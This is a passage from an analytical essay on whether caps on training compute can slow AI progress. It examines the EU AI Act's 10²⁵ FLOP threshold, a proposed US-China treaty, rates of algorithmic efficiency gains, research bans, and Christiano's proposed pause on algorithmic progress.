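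Byrnes wants researchers to develop alignment methods and safe test procedures for brain-like AI while such AI still seems irrelevant, because there may not be time later. Studying how the brain learns could, however, help somebody build the AI sooner. Research on the older brain structures that handle reward should be less risky in this way than research on the cortex, which is where he thinks the missing algorithm is.

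## Limits on computing power if little of it is needed

Slowing AI down would give researchers more time to work on alignment, and most detailed proposals for how governments could do this limit the computing power used for training. Such limits suit an AI that needs a huge data center, but they would do much less to slow one that somebody could train on a few graphics cards.

### Why rules count operations

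Regulators would rather judge an AI by what it can do, but nobody can reliably predict its abilities before training it. Training compute is a rough substitute. A company can calculate it in advance from the size of the model and the amount of data, and earlier models indicate what abilities a given amount tends to produce.

Large amounts of compute are also hard to hide, because the chips are expensive and come from very few suppliers. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips and that the Taiwanese company TSMC has about 90 percent of the market for making the most advanced processors. To make them, TSMC needs a machine that only the Dutch company ASML produces. China is developing its own supply chain, but a government could still find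 out where most new AI chips go by watching a handful of companies.

### A European threshold and a proposed ban

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Act allows training above this threshold but gives developers extra duties, which Agent Liability EU, a guide to the law, lists as adversarial testing, cybersecurity and incident reporting. These rules became enforceable in August 2026.

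The threshold dates from 2023, and by April 2026 tens of models were about to pass it (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The European Commission can change it on its own authority but hadn't committed to doing so. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). Raising it makes sense if the aim is to regulate only the largest models, but the present threshold is already about 4,000 times Byrnes's guess of 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP for human-level AI. The Act lets the Commission designate a smaller model with equally worrying capabilities, though the Commission would first have to know that the model existed.

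Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, want to stop the development of superintelligence altogether, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition that enforced these limits:

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run, which can use only methods on an official list |
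| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training for an existing model | Banned |

GPT-3 would have needed approval under these rules, and GPT-3.5 would have been illegal. Countries would also have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running unmonitored at full speed, they could perform 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach the cap of 10²⁴.

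No government has adopted the plan, and Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for it doesn't exist yet. Even with full compliance, its compute limits wouldn't cover the AI that Byrnes has in mind. Those 16 unmonitored H100s could do 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP in two days, and a run that small wouldn't need approval.

### How long a cap would last

A fixed cap also gets weaker as algorithms improve. Suppose that some dangerous ability now takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and that the compute needed for it falls by a factor of $g$ every year. The number of years before it fits under a cap of 10²⁴ is

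$$t = \frac{\ln(10^{26}/10^{24})}{\ln g} = \frac{\ln 100}{\ln g}$$

The answer depends heavily on which estimate of past progress one believes:

| Yearly gain | Basis for the rate | Years until the ability fits under the cap | Years of progress in a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | The trend Scher and colleagues cite | 4 | 6 |
| 1.9-fold | Forethought's figure for a fixed 10¹⁸ FLOP | 7 | 11 |
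| 1.3-fold | Roughly Byrnes's view of learning algorithms alone | 17.5 | 26 |

Four years is short for a treaty, while more than 17 would give governments time to notice the problem and lower the cap. The limit on unmonitored clusters would also have to come down. It would fall from 16 H100s to one in two and a half years at a threefold annual reduction, or in more than ten years at a 1.3-fold reduction.

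A sudden 1,000-fold gain would make these differences irrelevant. Training with 10²⁴ FLOP would immediately achieve what used to take 10²⁷, which is slightly more than OpenAI spent on GPT-6 Astra. If ordinary progress had been slow until then, governments would be even less prepared, because the jump would amount to 26 years of progress instead of six. To restore the old level of protection, they would have to lower the cap to 10²¹ FLOP. One gaming graphics card could perform that much computation in about four months, so governments would need to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were.

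The agreement's proponents know that caps on computing power are weaker if AI needs little of it. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut compute requirements 7.2-fold, equal to nearly two years of progress at once, and they worry that another such innovation could come with little warning. They also expect that AI methods other than deep learning would probably need far less compute, and say the agreement wouldn't survive if one succeeded. They therefore want to restrict research as well as training.

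### Byrnes and Forethought on what limits can do

Byrnes expects that once a method needing little computing power is known, tens of thousands of people and organizations around the world will be able to train a superintelligence from scratch. Governments would then gain only a little from knowing where the giant data centers are and what code they run.

Byrnes may be underrating one benefit of controls on data centers, which is that they could limit how many copies of the new AI anyone can run. If each copy needs one H100, someone who obeys the cluster rule can run 16 copies, compared with 1.5 million in the largest known data center. Working around the clock, 16 copies would do about 70 person-years of work a year. That limit would matter a great deal on the long path in *AI 2027*, but 16 copies would need only about five months to do the 30 person-years of work that Byrnes allows. The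 controls would therefore help least in the scenario he expects.

Forethought is more optimistic about hard caps because so much past progress depended on growing budgets. If a treaty stopped training runs from growing, that source of progress would end too, and the cap would last longer than Scher and colleagues fear. There would be less need for a research ban, which they call "controversial and normally a bad idea".

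The same reasoning counts against the *AI 2040* proposal, which would let training runs grow from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10³² by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress. Forethought argues that larger runs would make better algorithms too obvious to miss. If nobody had discovered the transformer until 2026, even a badly built one might have been 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, so researchers would have noticed the improvement without any special skill. If a new algorithm's advantage grew with compute at the same rate as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, based on curves fitted to those two designs, a threefold gain at 10²⁶ FLOP would become about 140-fold at 10³².

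Forethought's argument is persuasive for gradual improvements to LLMs, but it barely applies to a compact design, which by definition would work well with little computing power. A cap that could withstand decades of ordinary progress could therefore fail in a day if someone found such a design. The case for caps also has a gap even without a new design. Patel and Han measured a 12-fold gain from better training data at only 10¹⁹ FLOP, so developers could keep improving small models under a cap by giving them better text. To address this, Scher and colleagues include data selection and generation among the methods that need approval, but only for runs above 10²² FLOP.

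### Policing ideas

The draft agreement would restrict research on training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also restrict research on better AI chips and on ways to spread a training run over many small sites. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, would remain legal. The ban could extend beyond deep learning to brain-inspired AI, and even to connectomics, the mapping of connections between nerve cells, if such work seemed likely to lead to superintelligence.

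To enforce this, governments would interview researchers, track where they work, place auditors in high-risk organizations and offer asylum to whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier models. Intelligence agencies could plausibly keep track of that many people. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions know the basics. Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers could develop a different kind of AI on ordinary hardware, and such a project would be much harder to detect than a secret data center.

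One proposed precedent is nuclear secrecy. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, which a journalist had pieced together without access to classified documents. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. Few countries have built a hydrogen bomb since, largely because the materials are hard to make.

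Encryption software is a closer match for a compact design than uranium is, because anyone with an ordinary computer can use it. The United States restricted its export as a munition until 1996. Philip Zimmermann released an encryption program called PGP in 1991, and it soon spread abroad despite the restrictions. Supporters later exported the code legally by printing it in books, which volunteers in other countries scanned. A compact design might be no longer than PGP.

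Byrnes thinks governments are so unlikely to regulate experiments with small models that the idea isn't worth discussing. Secrecy could help if one group were far ahead and used its lead for careful testing, but he expects this would gain months at most.

In November 2026, Paul Christiano made a different proposal, that the leading companies should pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models' weights and their research secrets (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen. Christiano gives about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. He fears that China could steal it partway through an intelligence explosion, and that American companies would then feel unable to stop even if they saw their own models going wrong. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*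 (Mowshowitz 2026) describes the pause as also lasting until alignment is ready, which could take much longer.

Häggström (2026) emphasizes in *Timelines are getting crazy short* that stolen algorithms matter as well as stolen weights. Weights are easier to protect, because a model with a trillion of them fills about two terabytes and a company can limit how fast data leaves its computers. But an employee who understood a compact design could remember it. So if a company discovered such a design during the kind of research Christiano wants to pause, good computer security would not be enough to keep it secret. His proposal has the advantage of applying before the discovery, when there is nothing to steal. However, it wouldn't stop someone outside the leading companies from making the discovery, and if those companies kept adding chips during a long pause, the proposal would have the same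 problem as *AI 2040*.

### Whether a cap would speed up the search

Limits on compute might even bring a compact design closer, because companies that couldn't train larger models would have more reason to look for better methods. Scher and colleagues warn that banning only machine learning could push researchers toward new kinds of AI that escape the legal definition. Byrnes has a related worry that because public campaigns concentrate on LLMs, people working on alternatives can say they dislike LLMs too. Many already describe their work with reassuring words such as "controllability" and "robustness". A volunteer for the campaign group PauseAI replied to him that it objects to more capable AI of any kind.

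The best evidence on how developers respond to a shortage comes from American limits on chip exports to China. In 2024 DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules. DeepSeek's engineers wrote code to work around the slower connections and used a mixture-of-experts design. V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a seventh of GPT-4's training compute. The shortage probably encouraged DeepSeek to economize, but the result was a more efficient transformer rather than a new kind of AI.

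The 2025 ARC Prize winners also had limited hardware and adapted an existing LLM. University researchers have worked with small budgets for years without finding a compact design either. People short of compute seem mostly to get more out of the methods they already know. The EU threshold has had even less effect on model size, since companies keep training past it.

A worldwide cap would put much more pressure on the field than any of these, because it would apply to the richest laboratories, which have so far been able to buy more chips instead of looking for a different method. Those laboratories would still own their chips, however. The largest known data center could do about 50 runs of 10²⁴ FLOP a day, so if the cap limited the size of each run but not the number of runs, its owner could use it to test small designs. The draft agreement closes part of this loophole by counting a large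 automated search over training settings as a single run, and its list of approved methods would close most of the rest.

A cap on computing power would still prevent companies from training stronger AI researchers, which might otherwise find the compact design themselves. How much this helps depends on what existing models can do. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using them, because in August 2025 the models didn't seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. A year later, Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development. Inspectors would now have to check how people use models as well as what they train, and Scher and colleagues expect checking use to be much harder.
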